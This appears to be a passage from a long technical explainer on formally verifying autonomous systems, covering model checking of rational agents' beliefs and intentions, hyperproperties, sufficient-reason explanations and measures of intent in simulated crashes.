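| No | Yes | Yes | Does not accelerate | Does not accelerate |

The altered program can therefore break the property in two of the 16 combinations. In the counterexample, the car in front is too close, the driver presses the accelerator but not the brake, and the agent accelerates.

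If the car drove itself for a million test miles and nobody touched the pedals, the test would cover only four of the 16 combinations, and the two programs would behave identically in all four. Tests in which the driver accelerated only on a clear road would also miss the fault.

A tester would have to try sequences of combinations, not just each of the 16 combinations once, because the order of events matters. The faulty plan starts when the driver begins to press the accelerator. If the driver is already pressing it when the gap becomes too small, a different plan makes the car brake. There are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 sequences of length five. The model checker can cover them because most lead to states it has already reached, and it needs to explore each state only once.

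Four of the 16 combinations have the driver accelerating and braking at the same time. This might look like a pure artefact of the over-approximation, but as Dennis and her co-authors point out, a faulty sensor could well report it. (So could a driver with a foot on each pedal.)

The team took the meaning of "safe" in this property from an earlier study, which had used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to show that cars following a certain distance rule never collide. Under this rule, the rear car may accelerate only if it could still stop behind the front car after accelerating throughout its reaction time, even if the front car braked as hard as possible. The earlier study covered the physics but not goals such as reaching the speed limit. The model checking shows that adding such goals does not make the agent break the rule, as long as other software calculates "safe" correctly.

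### Satellites that had already passed their tests

The satellite program was a harder test of the method because its developers had not written it with verification in mind. It controlled small satellites that had to take up positions in a formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines so the satellite could switch lines if one broke.

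The developers tested the program in simulation, using a "gremlin" program to cause hardware failures at chosen moments. They also ran the software on physical test satellites in a laboratory and pushed the satellites off course by hand. Once the system worked, they gave its decision procedure to AJPF.

The model checking exposed several situations that the program had no plan for, all involving information that changed quickly. In one, the satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received a report that another thruster had broken. In another, it had just repaired a thruster when a new fault was reported in the same one. The team added plans for these situations. Neither the gremlin nor the laboratory tests had revealed the gaps, though it is unclear how much harm they could have done in orbit.

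The team then proved several properties on a laptop. Each state in the table pairs a program state with an automaton state.

| Situation | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster breaks | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Only the x thruster can break, and repairs work | The same | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any thruster can break | The satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
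| A leader directs four satellites, and none has a fault | Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it will eventually believe they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds |

All four results assume that something outside the decision procedure works. The first, for example, assumes that the satellite receives a route whenever it requests one and believes it has arrived after following it. The fourth assumes that every satellite eventually reports back to the leader. Dennis and her co-authors see an advantage in stating these assumptions in the property, where an assessor can read them, rather than burying them in a simulator's code.

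The number of states only roughly predicts how long a check takes. The leader's check took almost as long as the one with 16,609 states, with only a fifth as many, because some programs do much more reasoning between one state and the next.

### State explosion

Even 16,609 states is a small number for a computer. AJPF is slow partly because of how it works, but even with a faster tool, the number of combinations would soon become a problem, as it does in all model checking. Each additional yes/no percept doubles that number, so n percepts give 2ⁿ combinations. The cruise control had four percepts, which give 16 combinations, and a second version that could change lanes had seven, which give 128.

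The satellite's software could report that the satellite was close to any of eight positions, that it had a route to any of them, and that any of three thrusters was broken. If each report can be present or absent independently of the others, there are 2¹⁹ combinations, or more than 500,000, before counting which fuel line each thruster is using. AJPF would have to branch this many ways every time the satellite acted, and this growth in the number of states is called state explosion.

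The team kept the checks small by leaving cases out. The single-satellite checks covered only the middle position in the formation. In the second row of the table, the y and z thrusters could not break. To include those failures, the team would have had to add assumptions about thruster repair to the property, and the automaton for the longer property was too large to build in a reasonable time. The checks on groups of satellites left out thruster failures, corrupted messages, and messages from unknown senders.

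These omissions matter to an assessor because AJPF examined every decision only within the cases that the team gave it. The second check could have missed a fault that occurs only when two different thrusters break during the same manoeuvre, just as a test could. But the paper lists the inputs for each property, so a reader can see which ones are missing, which is rarely as clear from a list of completed tests.

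Checking each agent separately greatly reduces the number of states to search. When the researchers checked how the agents form a line, the leader's check had 1,381 states and a follower's had 472. Checking one leader and four followers as a single system could have involved up to 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or almost 70 trillion. The researchers instead checked the leader on the assumption that the followers report back, and separately checked that a follower does report once it is in position, provided that its route planning works. They can then combine the two results logically, but someone still has to show that messages arrive.

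Keeping exact numbers out of the decision procedure also makes checking easier. If an agent receives a raw 32-bit reading, a checker that tries each value has to branch 4.3 billion ways, compared with two if the agent receives only "safe" or "not safe". This abstraction makes the cruise control easy to check. But other software then has to compare the reading with the threshold, and any fault in that comparison will be in that software instead of the decision procedure.

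### Asking a constraint solver about all environments at once

Engineers can also avoid trying values one by one by using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Suppose the fault with the one bad input in four billion comes from a line of code that chooses the dangerous action if the input equals 3,141,592,653. A solver can find this value almost immediately by treating the input as an unknown in an equation. (A fault buried in complicated arithmetic might still defeat it.)

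In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues applied this approach to a drone that must fly from one place to another and land. They asked whether its flying rules work for every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within stated limits.

The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, and each move uses some of its battery. Its rules are fixed in advance. It normally takes the step that brings it closer to its destination, but it climbs one cell if that step would hit an obstacle and moves sideways if the step would enter a no-fly zone. To succeed, it must land at its destination within K steps without entering a forbidden cell or running out of battery.

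Let θ stand for an arrangement of the surroundings: the corners and heights of the obstacles, the edges of the no-fly zones and the altitude limit. The solver looks for a θ within the limits and a sequence of drone states X₀, …, X_K such that the drone follows its rules and still breaks a requirement:

∃θ ∃X₀, …, X_K : Run(X₀, …, X_K, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X₀, …, X_K, θ)

Here Run means that the drone follows its rules in the arrangement θ, and Φ means that the mission succeeds. If the solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample that includes a map and a flight path. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the rules work for every arrangement within the limits, for up to K steps.

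One such query can cover an enormous number of scenarios. The team defined a "safe" region, where obstacles and no-fly zones are away from the drone's usual path. With two of each, the published ranges for this region allow about 50 quadrillion arrangements. A simulator running a million arrangements per second would need about 1,600 years to run them all.

The solver, Z3, answered almost all queries in seconds. Across five grids, the largest 125 cells along each side, it completed about 71,000 queries for the safe region and found no violations. A few others hit the ten-minute time limit. The slowest completed query, with four obstacles and four zones on the largest grid, took 16.4 seconds. In a "risky" region, where obstacles and zones lay on or near the usual path, all 10,766 queries on the three largest grids produced a counterexample. The paper does not give comparable results for the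 two smaller grids.

The speed is impressive, but the answers are not very surprising. In the safe region's worked example, the drone never goes beyond row 28 of the grid and every obstacle and zone starts at row 38 or later, so a person could see from a map that they will not meet. In the risky region's example, the solver took 0.41 seconds to place a no-fly zone across the start of the route. A harder and more useful test would be a region near the boundary between the two, where some arrangements might be safe and others not. A counterexample also doesn't show how common such failures are, because the solver gives the same answer whether one arrangement among 50 quadrillion is bad or a billion are.

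The result also holds only in a very simplified world. The obstacles and zones never move, and the model leaves out wind and speed. It checks the drone's safety only at the grid points the drone visits, not between them. The search stops at step K, which was 30 in one worked example and 14 in the other, so it misses anything that would go wrong later. AJPF doesn't limit the length of a run in this way, because it recognizes states it has already visited. Its verification environments can also change the percepts every time the agent acts.

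Ul Ain and her co-authors chose these simplifications so that they could check the flying rules before anyone had settled on a particular drone or controller. But the rules are a hand-built model, like the one NASA wrote in 1997. Before an assessor could apply the result to a real drone, someone would have to show that the drone's software follows the same rules.

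## Proving what a decision depends on

Each property that AJPF checked for the cruise control and the satellites concerns a single run. If the car accelerates without believing that the distance is safe, that run breaks the rule, whatever happens in other runs. But an assessor may also want to know which factors a decision depends on, such as whether the speed of the flooded road affected what Waymo's car did. No single run can show this, because the answer depends on what the car would have done on a slower road.

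### Braking by day and by night

Suppose a car's decision procedure receives three percepts: whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the obstacle is a person, and whether it is daylight. The engineers want the car to brake for any obstacle, but the program contains this rule:

brake if obstacle AND (person OR daylight)

| Ahead of the car | In daylight | At night |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Brakes | Brakes |
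| An obstacle that is not a person | Brakes | Does not brake |
| Nothing | Does not brake | Does not brake |

At night, the car would drive into a fallen tree. A million daytime tests would not reveal this fault, because in daylight the car does what the engineers wanted. Night tests that used only pedestrians would not reveal it either.

A night test with a fallen tree would show that the car fails to brake, but not whether the lack of daylight is the reason. A car that brakes only for people would also fail. To find out, the tester has to repeat the test with the same tree in daylight. If the car brakes this time, that proves its decision depends on daylight, because nothing else in the input changed (assuming that the program makes no random choices).

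Proving that a decision does not depend on a factor is much harder, because the decision must be the same in both situations of every such pair. The braking rule has only four pairs, one for each combination of the other two percepts. With 30 other yes/no percepts, there would be about a billion. If a tester tried a million random pairs and never saw a difference, the 3/n bound would show with 95% confidence that daylight matters in fewer than three in a million situations of the kind sampled, but it would not prove that daylight never matters.

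### Properties that compare runs

Security researchers met this problem when they tried to define what it means for a program to keep a secret. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed non-interference, which requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. The requirement that daylight have no effect on braking has the same form.

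Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explained in *Hyperproperties* why non-interference is not a property of individual runs. A system has an ordinary property if each of its runs is acceptable on its own. Under non-interference, whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. They therefore introduced hyperproperties, which classify a system's whole set of runs as acceptable or unacceptable.

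A test that judges one run at a time cannot check whether a car's braking ignores daylight. A car that always brakes and a car that never brakes both ignore daylight, so the test would have to accept every run of both. These include a run in which the first car brakes for a tree in daylight and one in which the second hits the tree at night. Now consider a faulty car that brakes for the tree in daylight but hits it at night. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the other two cars, so it would pass.

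With d(x) again for the decision on input x, independence from daylight means that

for all x and x′ that differ only in daylight, d(x) = d(x′)

Many other requirements compare runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness among them, which means that a small disturbance does not push a system far from its expected path. Another such requirement is that Apollo should not crash after being given more room. A single run can show a crash, but a tester needs at least two to see that the extra room made the outcome worse.

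### Running two copies side by side

A verifier that handles only single runs can still check independence if an engineer gives it two copies of the program. This technique is called self-composition. The engineer renames every variable in the second copy so that the copies cannot affect each other, and then treats the pair as one larger program. For the braking rule, both copies receive the same percepts about obstacles and people, but each has its own daylight percept. The requirement is now an ordinary property of one run of the larger program:

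G (brake₁ ↔ brake₂)

This means that at every moment either both copies brake or neither does. The verifier has to check 16 combinations of two shared percepts and two separate ones. It would find the counterexample in which both copies face an obstacle that is not a person, but one is in daylight and brakes while the other is in darkness and does not. This is the same case as the pair of tests with the fallen tree, but the verifier would find it without anyone having to think of a fallen tree.

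Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if at most k finite runs are always enough to show that a system breaks a hyperproperty, a verifier can check that hyperproperty as an ordinary property of k copies of the system combined into one program. Checking independence takes two copies. Engineers can therefore often use their existing tools. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that standard temporal logic is enough for the combined program. In a talk, *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider described using self-composition with existing tools that check high-level designs of industrial systems.

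Comparing whole runs also matters because programs have memory. A car might record at dusk that night has fallen and use that record when it brakes an hour later. A tester who changed only the latest daylight percept would then see no difference in the braking. The two-copy check would detect the difference, because the copies can receive different daylight percepts at any point in the run.

The main difficulty is the number of states. Two copies of a program with 16,609 states, as many as in the largest satellite check, could have up to 276 million pairs of states. The search may reach far fewer, since copies that receive nearly the same inputs will often be in the same state.

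If a program makes random choices, two copies of it can decide differently even though daylight has no influence, so *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) uses a weaker requirement for such programs. For the car, the requirement would be roughly that any sequence of decisions possible in daylight is also possible at night, and vice versa. This takes more work to check, because the verifier has to show that every run has a matching run. According to Finkbeiner, each further switch between "for every run" and "there is a run" increases the work exponentially.

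The weaker requirement can also fail when a programmer fills in the details of a design. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen at random. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system meets the weaker requirement. But if a programmer removes the first two options, the system always reveals the secret. Removing runs cannot break the stricter requirement that two copies always agree, so a proof of it for an over-approximation of the environment also holds for the real environment.

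### Choosing what to hold fixed

The two-copy check changes the daylight percept, not the daylight itself. Suppose the rule were simply to brake for people. A verifier could prove that the decision does not depend on the daylight percept. But a camera may miss more people in the dark, and the car would then brake for fewer pedestrians at night. The assessor would need to test the sensing to find this fault.

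One percept can also act as a proxy for another. If the faulty rule used "headlights on" instead of "night", a check that kept the headlights the same in both copies would find no dependence on daylight. The engineer could let the headlights vary too, but would have to identify every other percept that tends to change at dusk, because the verifier can't choose which percepts to vary.

Not every dependence is a fault, since a car probably should drive more slowly in the dark. Someone has to decide which factors may affect which decisions before a proof of independence is useful.

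### Sufficient reasons

The two-copy check covers every decision a program can make, but after an accident, an investigator may be more interested in a single decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed from it.

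When the car with the faulty rule brakes for a person in daylight, its decision has two sufficient reasons:

- there is an obstacle and it is a person;
- there is an obstacle and it is daylight.

Each is enough by itself. The obstacle appears in both, so it is necessary, and the car would not have braked without it.

A tester who changed one fact at a time might miss that braking depends on whether the obstacle is a person and whether it is daylight. The car would still brake if the obstacle were not a person, because it is daylight, and it would still brake at night, because the obstacle is a person. It would drive on only if both facts changed.

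Darwiche and Hirth use sufficient reasons to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as an applicant's ethnicity, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature. If daylight is the protected feature, braking for the person is not biased, because the first reason does not include daylight. Driving on towards the tree at night is biased, because its only sufficient reason is that the obstacle is not a person and it is night.

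They also prove that if even one sufficient reason for one decision includes a protected feature, the rule must make a biased decision somewhere. Under the braking rule, for example, an obstacle and daylight together guarantee braking, but an obstacle alone does not. There must therefore be a case, necessarily at night, in which there is an obstacle and the car does not brake. Changing only the daylight in that case would make the car brake. An investigator who had the rule could thus prove that it depends on daylight by analysing a single daytime decision, even though the car behaved correctly.

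A rule can depend on a condition that does not appear in any sufficient reason for a particular decision. For example, when the road is clear in daylight, the only sufficient reason for not braking is that there is no obstacle. That reason does not include daylight, even though the rule depends on daylight.

Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a made-up college admissions rule in which coming from a rich hometown is the protected feature. Two applicants, Robin and Scott, both come from rich hometowns, passed the entrance exam, and have good grades and work experience. They differ only in that Scott has applied before. The rule admits both. Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons, two of which do not include the hometown, so it is unbiased. All four of Scott's include it, and he would have been rejected if he came from a poorer hometown. Someone who saw only the two admissions could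 not have known that Scott's depended on his hometown while Robin's did not.

### The cost of finding a reason

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all is often impractical. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing any reasons by first converting the classifier into a logical circuit of a special form that gives the same output for every input. They can then test a decision for bias in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Getting a circuit of manageable size is the difficult part.

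In a second line of research, João Marques-Silva and colleagues look for one sufficient reason at a time. They call it an abductive explanation, because abduction means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), those facts must be consistent with a logical description of the model and imply its prediction.

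A common method, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) applies to neural networks, starts with all the facts and tries to remove them one by one. For the person in daylight, it might proceed as follows:

1. Remove "obstacle". The decision could now change, so put it back.
2. Remove "person". An obstacle and daylight still guarantee braking, so leave it out.
3. Remove "daylight". An obstacle alone does not guarantee braking, so put it back.

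The result is "obstacle and daylight". If the method had tried "daylight" before "person", it would have found "obstacle and person" instead. An investigator who read only that explanation might have concluded that daylight was irrelevant. One explanation is enough to prove the decision was guaranteed, but it does not list everything that matters.

Each step requires a proof, and proofs about neural networks are slow to compute. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds them up by first trying each proof on a smaller network that merges similar neurons. The researchers explained 100 decisions for each of three kinds of images, and compared their method with the standard exact one and with Anchors, a popular tool that relies on sampling. The table shows the average times and how often the set of pixels that Anchors returned guaranteed the decision.

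| Images | Standard exact method | Bassan and colleagues | Anchors | Anchors' answers that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 25% |
| Small colour photos | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.1 seconds | 17% |

The exact answers are always sufficient, but computing one for one traffic sign took almost three hours, which is far too slow for routine use. The sampling tool is fast, but its answers are usually wrong. It can miss the one change that would alter the decision, like the tester who found no problem in a million pairs.

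*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by removing many pixels at once. Two pixels can each be unimportant alone but decisive together, like "person" and "daylight" in the braking example, so it isn't safe to remove every pixel that seemed irrelevant when tested separately. *FAME* therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of the whole group. This method produced such explanations for a ResNet, a larger type of image network, on the same kind of small photos. The limit can overestimate the combined effect, so an explanation may contain pixels it does not need.

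These advances don't yet answer questions like the one about daylight. In both studies, the guarantee holds only if the remaining pixels change by no more than a set amount, and nightfall changes almost every pixel by a lot. A list of pixels is also little help to someone who wants to know whether the car reacted to the person or the light. Sufficient reasons are much more useful for a decision procedure whose inputs already have names such as "obstacle" and "person".

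The guarantee also covers only the decision as someone has defined it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) explains that, for a classifier, this means the predicted class. If the class is "brake", the same facts might guarantee that the system brakes but not how hard.

### Three cars that made the same mistake

In *Put the Car on the Stand* (2023), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues investigated a simulated crash by asking what the driving program's decision depended on. They trained three versions of the program. The "standard" version earned rewards for speed and heavy penalties for crashing, the "impatient" one earned rewards only for speed, and the "pathological" one earned large rewards for crashes. In the test, another car approached an intersection with its right turn signal on. All three versions pulled out without the right of way, and each time, the other car went straight and the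 two collided.

An investigator who knew only what happened could not have told the versions apart. The team therefore translated the possible paths through each program into logic and used the solver Z3 to check whether the car would have moved regardless of the other car's turn signal. The impatient and pathological versions would have, but the standard version would not, so its decision depended on the signal. The team then also let the other car's position vary. The impatient version still always moved, but the pathological one sometimes waited.

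Each question about the signal took about eight seconds, and each one that involved the position took two to five minutes. These times include the translation into logic. Because the method analyses the whole program, it can also catch faults in the ordinary code around a learned component. However, it works only for programs without random choices, and each answer covers only the changes to the recorded situation that the investigator specified. An investigator who never asked about the other car's position would not have distinguished the impatient car from the pathological one.

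Judson and colleagues say they want to find out with what purpose the car moved. They use "purpose" in a limited sense. If a car's answers fit those of a driver who wants to cause crashes, an investigator may treat it as having that purpose, however the program works inside. This may well be enough for a court, which can't inspect a human driver's thoughts either. But the conclusion is based only on behaviour in real and hypothetical situations, and two programs that give the same answers can work very differently.

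### The same reasons in different programs

One programmer might write the braking rule so that the program first checks whether the obstacle is a person and, if so, brakes without checking anything else. Another might have the program check for daylight first. The two programs make the same decision in every situation, so every decision has the same sufficient reasons in both.

When the first program brakes for a person in daylight, "obstacle and daylight" is still a sufficient reason for the decision, although the program never checked for daylight. The second program brakes in the same situation without checking whether the obstacle is a person. An investigator would have to look inside the program to see which check made the car brake, as with the two versions of the inspection robot's program.

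## Proving what the system believed and intended when it chose

A rational agent stores its beliefs and goals as data and uses them when it chooses a plan. An investigator can therefore read them after an accident, and a model checker can read them in every state the program can reach.

### What the agent stores

Most rational agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which began as a philosophical account of how people plan. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) describes the model's four parts. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, also called goals, are what it wants to achieve. Intentions are its commitments to pursue particular goals, and plans are sets of actions for achieving those goals.

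Dennis and her co-authors write their agents in the Gwendolen language. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or belief. The guard lists what the agent must believe before it can use the plan, and the body lists what it then does. In the eating example from 2013, the trigger is the goal of eating, the guard is the agent's belief that it has money but no food, and the body is going to the shop and eating.

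AJPF, the model checker for these agents, can evaluate five kinds of statement about them, which Dennis and colleagues define as follows.

| Statement | AJPF counts it as true when |
|---|---|
| The agent believes f | f follows from its stored beliefs, by the inference rules of the programming language |
| The agent has the goal f | f is in its set of goals |
| The agent intends f | f is in its set of goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve f |
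| The agent does f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |
| f is perceptible | f holds in the simulated environment, whether or not the agent has noticed |

A robot that wants to recharge but has no usable plan for doing so therefore has a goal but no intention.

These definitions make statements about beliefs as precise as statements about any other variable, but they also limit what those statements can express. AJPF doesn't allow statements about the future inside a belief. It can check whether the agent believes a road is blocked, but not whether the agent believes the road will eventually be blocked, unless the programmer has given that prediction its own name. AJPF also updates its record only at certain points in a run, so it could miss a belief that the agent stores and deletes between those points.

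### From what happens to what the agent chooses

Engineers usually express safety as the requirement that nothing bad ever happens:

G ¬bad

Dennis and colleagues replace this with a requirement about the agent's beliefs:

G B ¬bad

The formula G B ¬bad means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. The description in words is slightly different. It says the agent never believes that something bad is happening, which would be G ¬B bad. An agent that stores nothing about danger satisfies the version in words but not the one in symbols.

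Neither version mentions choices. *Verifying autonomous systems* supplies the connection. If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it should never intend φ:

B(φ → F bad) → G ¬I φ

Read literally, this bans φ forever, even if the agent later learns that φ is harmless. A version that keeps up with the agent's beliefs would be

G (B(φ → F bad) → ¬I φ)

AJPF can't check either formula as written, because both contain a statement about the future inside a belief. The programmer has to give the agent a simpler belief, such as "φ is dangerous", and check that the agent never intends φ while it holds that belief. Someone still has to decide when the agent should store that belief.

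Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for checking choices instead of outcomes partly because we lack an exact model of the world, and partly because we judge people in a similar way. We say that someone behaved safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see, even if it turned out badly.

The point about models is hard to dispute, but the comparison with people is weaker, because we also blame people for what they should have known. A driver who never checks the mirror can't excuse a collision by saying the lane seemed clear. An agent could behave like this driver and still satisfy the formula, which covers only how the agent uses the beliefs it has. If the agent decides when to gather information, engineers can also require it to gather enough.

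### Accidental and deliberate danger

An investigator can use the belief formula to distinguish deliberate danger from accidental danger. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, the danger is deliberate if the agent knew about it and went ahead anyway. It is accidental, and the agent "innocent", if the agent's beliefs were too inaccurate to reveal it. The article suggests that the public may care about the difference because few safeguards could protect people from a vindictive robot. A successful proof rules out deliberate danger in every run it covers, but not accidental danger.

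By this definition, a system can create danger deliberately even if nobody involved wished any harm. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses a condition, so that a robot enters a room only if it believes the floor is unsafe. The robot then endangers itself deliberately, although the cause is a programming mistake. The distinction between deliberate and accidental danger still helps investigators find the fault after an accident. The fault is in the plans if the danger was deliberate, but if it was accidental, investigators should start with the sensors and the code that turns their readings into beliefs.

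### A robot that looks for survivors

The search-and-rescue robot shows what a proof about beliefs can establish. Dennis and colleagues place it on a grid after an earthquake, with a person somewhere in the rubble. Its sensors detect the person only when the robot is in the same square. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave.

The robot picks a square it hasn't checked, records that square as its position, and moves there. If it sees nobody, it records the square as empty and picks another. If it sees a person, it records that it has found someone and sends the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble. It can leave once it has found someone or believes the whole area is empty.

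The team first asked AJPF to check that the robot never leaves without a reason:

G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

AJPF found no violation, whatever the robot's sensors reported. The result concerns only the robot's beliefs. If the survivor is too deep in the rubble for the sensors to detect, the robot will leave falsely believing that the area is empty. The researchers still consider this the best decision it could have made with the information it had.

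The property is weak by itself, because a robot that never decides to leave would satisfy it, and so would a robot without a map. The program treats the area as empty if the robot believes that every square it knows about is empty. If it knows of no squares, this condition is automatically true, so the robot would leave without searching.

The property that AJPF proved for the three-by-three grid does require a real search, at least as far as the robot can tell, because a robot that never sees a human must come to believe that it has been in all nine squares:

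G ¬B human → (F B at(0,0) ∧ F B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ F B at(2,2))

The robot without a map would have failed this check.

To conclude that the robot really finds the survivor, the team needed three assumptions about the world:

- the robot believes that it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square;
- the robot believes that it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the survivor stays in one square.

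Suppose the robot never believes it sees a human. AJPF's result implies that it will eventually believe it is in the survivor's square. The movement assumption means that it really is there, and the survivor has not moved. The sensor assumption then means that it believes it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot must at some moment believe it sees a human, and because its sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square. The Logics Workbench, an automated theorem prover, confirmed this argument for the three-by-three grid.

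The assumption about movement matters because, in the published code, the robot records its new position before it sends the command to move. If its wheels jammed, it could believe it had visited all nine squares without leaving the first, and AJPF's result would still be true. The proof shows only that the program works through its list of squares, so tests of the motors are needed to show that the robot physically moves to each one.

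The robot that lifts the rubble shows why intentions are useful. In one version, it concludes that the survivor is free once it has moved some rubble. In a more careful version, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. The sensors might never report this, so AJPF can't prove that the careful robot will ever believe the survivor is free. It did prove that the robot will try:

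B human(X,Y) → F (I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

If the lifting robot believes a person is at some position, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. If the team also assumes that whenever the robot intends to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear, AJPF can prove that a message from the searching robot leads to the belief that the person is free.

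The theorem about the less careful robot needs no such assumption, because it is easier to prove that a robot will believe in its own success if it accepts poor evidence. An assessor who compared only the theorems might think this one stronger and wrongly prefer the less careful robot.

### Running a red light

Sifakis distinguishes more generally between behavioural and cognitive properties. Behavioural properties, such as safety, security and usefulness, depend only on a system's inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties also depend on how the system uses its knowledge to decide. An agent that runs a red light may not know the traffic rules, or it may know them and take the risk because something else has priority. Similarly, if an agent says that the Earth is flat, nobody can tell whether it is lying without knowing what it knows.

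He expresses the irresponsible case as a formula. Agent x acts irresponsibly if it performs action a while knowing that its norms, the rules it has stored about what it may do, prohibit a:

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, a is prohibited)

He doesn't hold the system responsible if it performs action a without knowing this. AJPF can check a very similar property of a rational agent with stored norms, namely that the agent never runs a red light while believing that this is prohibited. One difference is that AJPF checks beliefs, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Dennis and her co-authors hoped to add knowledge to AJPF later.

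Sifakis claims that observing a system's behaviour isn't enough to determine its cognitive properties. A year earlier, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) took the same position in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, where they wrote that nobody can decide whether an agent acts ethically without knowing whether it is aware of the ethical rules.

He is right if settling a property means proving it. The two versions of the inspection robot's program stop on exactly the same inputs but hold different beliefs, so an observer could never tell them apart by watching them. But behaviour can still be good evidence of what a system believes. If a car stops at every red light except when an ambulance is behind it, it very probably knows the rule.

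Behaviour can also show that a system lacks some of the properties that Sifakis calls cognitive. One is rationality, which requires a system to solve equivalent problems in similar ways and to pass an easier test if it can pass a harder one. He cites the experiments on Apollo and the other autopilots to show that AI driving systems are not rational. Those experiments recorded only what the cars did. They could show that an autopilot was not rational, but no number of good results could have proved that it was.

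### Inferring intent from behaviour

If a system has no readable intentions, an investigator can still measure how closely it behaves like a system that has them. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) developed such a measure in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* for deciding whether a car meant to hit a pedestrian. They write that with a BDI agent, an investigator can read the intentions directly in the code. They also consider it plausible that manufacturers should face a higher standard if their agents harm people intentionally rather than negligently or by accident.

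For other systems, they build a model that gives the probability of each possible result of each action. A probabilistic model checker then calculates three probabilities of a collision from a given state: P for the car's actual way of driving, P_max for the way of driving most likely to cause a collision, and P_min for the way least likely to. They exclude unreasonable ways of driving, such as stopping when nobody is near. Two numbers summarise the result:

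intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

Suppose a car trying to hit the pedestrian would succeed 90% of the time, a car trying to avoid the pedestrian would still hit them 10% of the time, and the actual car hits them 70% of the time. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the car's choices made a large difference. The intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so the car is three quarters of the way from the best driving to the worst.

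In the team's case study, a parked truck blocked the car's view of a crosswalk, the road was slippery, and the car hit a pedestrian. The quotient was 0.73, but the researchers drew no conclusion because the scope was only 0.18, meaning the car could hardly have changed the outcome. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. They required a scope of at least 0.5, and counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

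| Driving program | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The first program is the one from the original analysis, so the extra scenarios turned an unclear case into a fairly clear one. But a high quotient doesn't necessarily mean the car was aiming at anyone. A car that drives fast and ignores pedestrians might hit them almost as often as one that tries to. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that a random agent might behave the same way by chance. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because they don't know what the agent believes. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings, and a neural network would first have to be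 translated into a form the model checker can use.

### Passing by believing nothing

An agent can satisfy a property about its beliefs and still act unsafely. If it never believes anything is unsafe, it will never choose an option it believes to be unsafe, however recklessly it behaves. This could easily happen by mistake. If one part of a program stores "unsafe" and a plan checks for "not_safe", the warning will have no effect, but the property "the agent never enters a room that it believes to be not_safe" will still hold in every run.

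Engineers can avoid much of this problem by requiring a positive belief. The cruise-control agent may accelerate only if it believes that the distance is safe, so it can't accelerate if it has no belief about the distance. But an agent that never believes anything is safe will also pass, even though it never moves, so the engineers need a second property to show that the agent makes progress.

They can also check whether the warning belief ever occurs. They ask AJPF to prove that the agent never believes "unsafe", and hope that the proof fails. A counterexample would show how the belief can arise. If the proof succeeds, the original safety result is empty. A further check is that the agent always takes up a warning that its surroundings offer, with P for "is perceptible":

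G (P unsafe → F B unsafe)

None of this can show that the warning arrives when the floor really is unsafe. That requires the separate analysis of the sensing, so an assessor needs to see both results.

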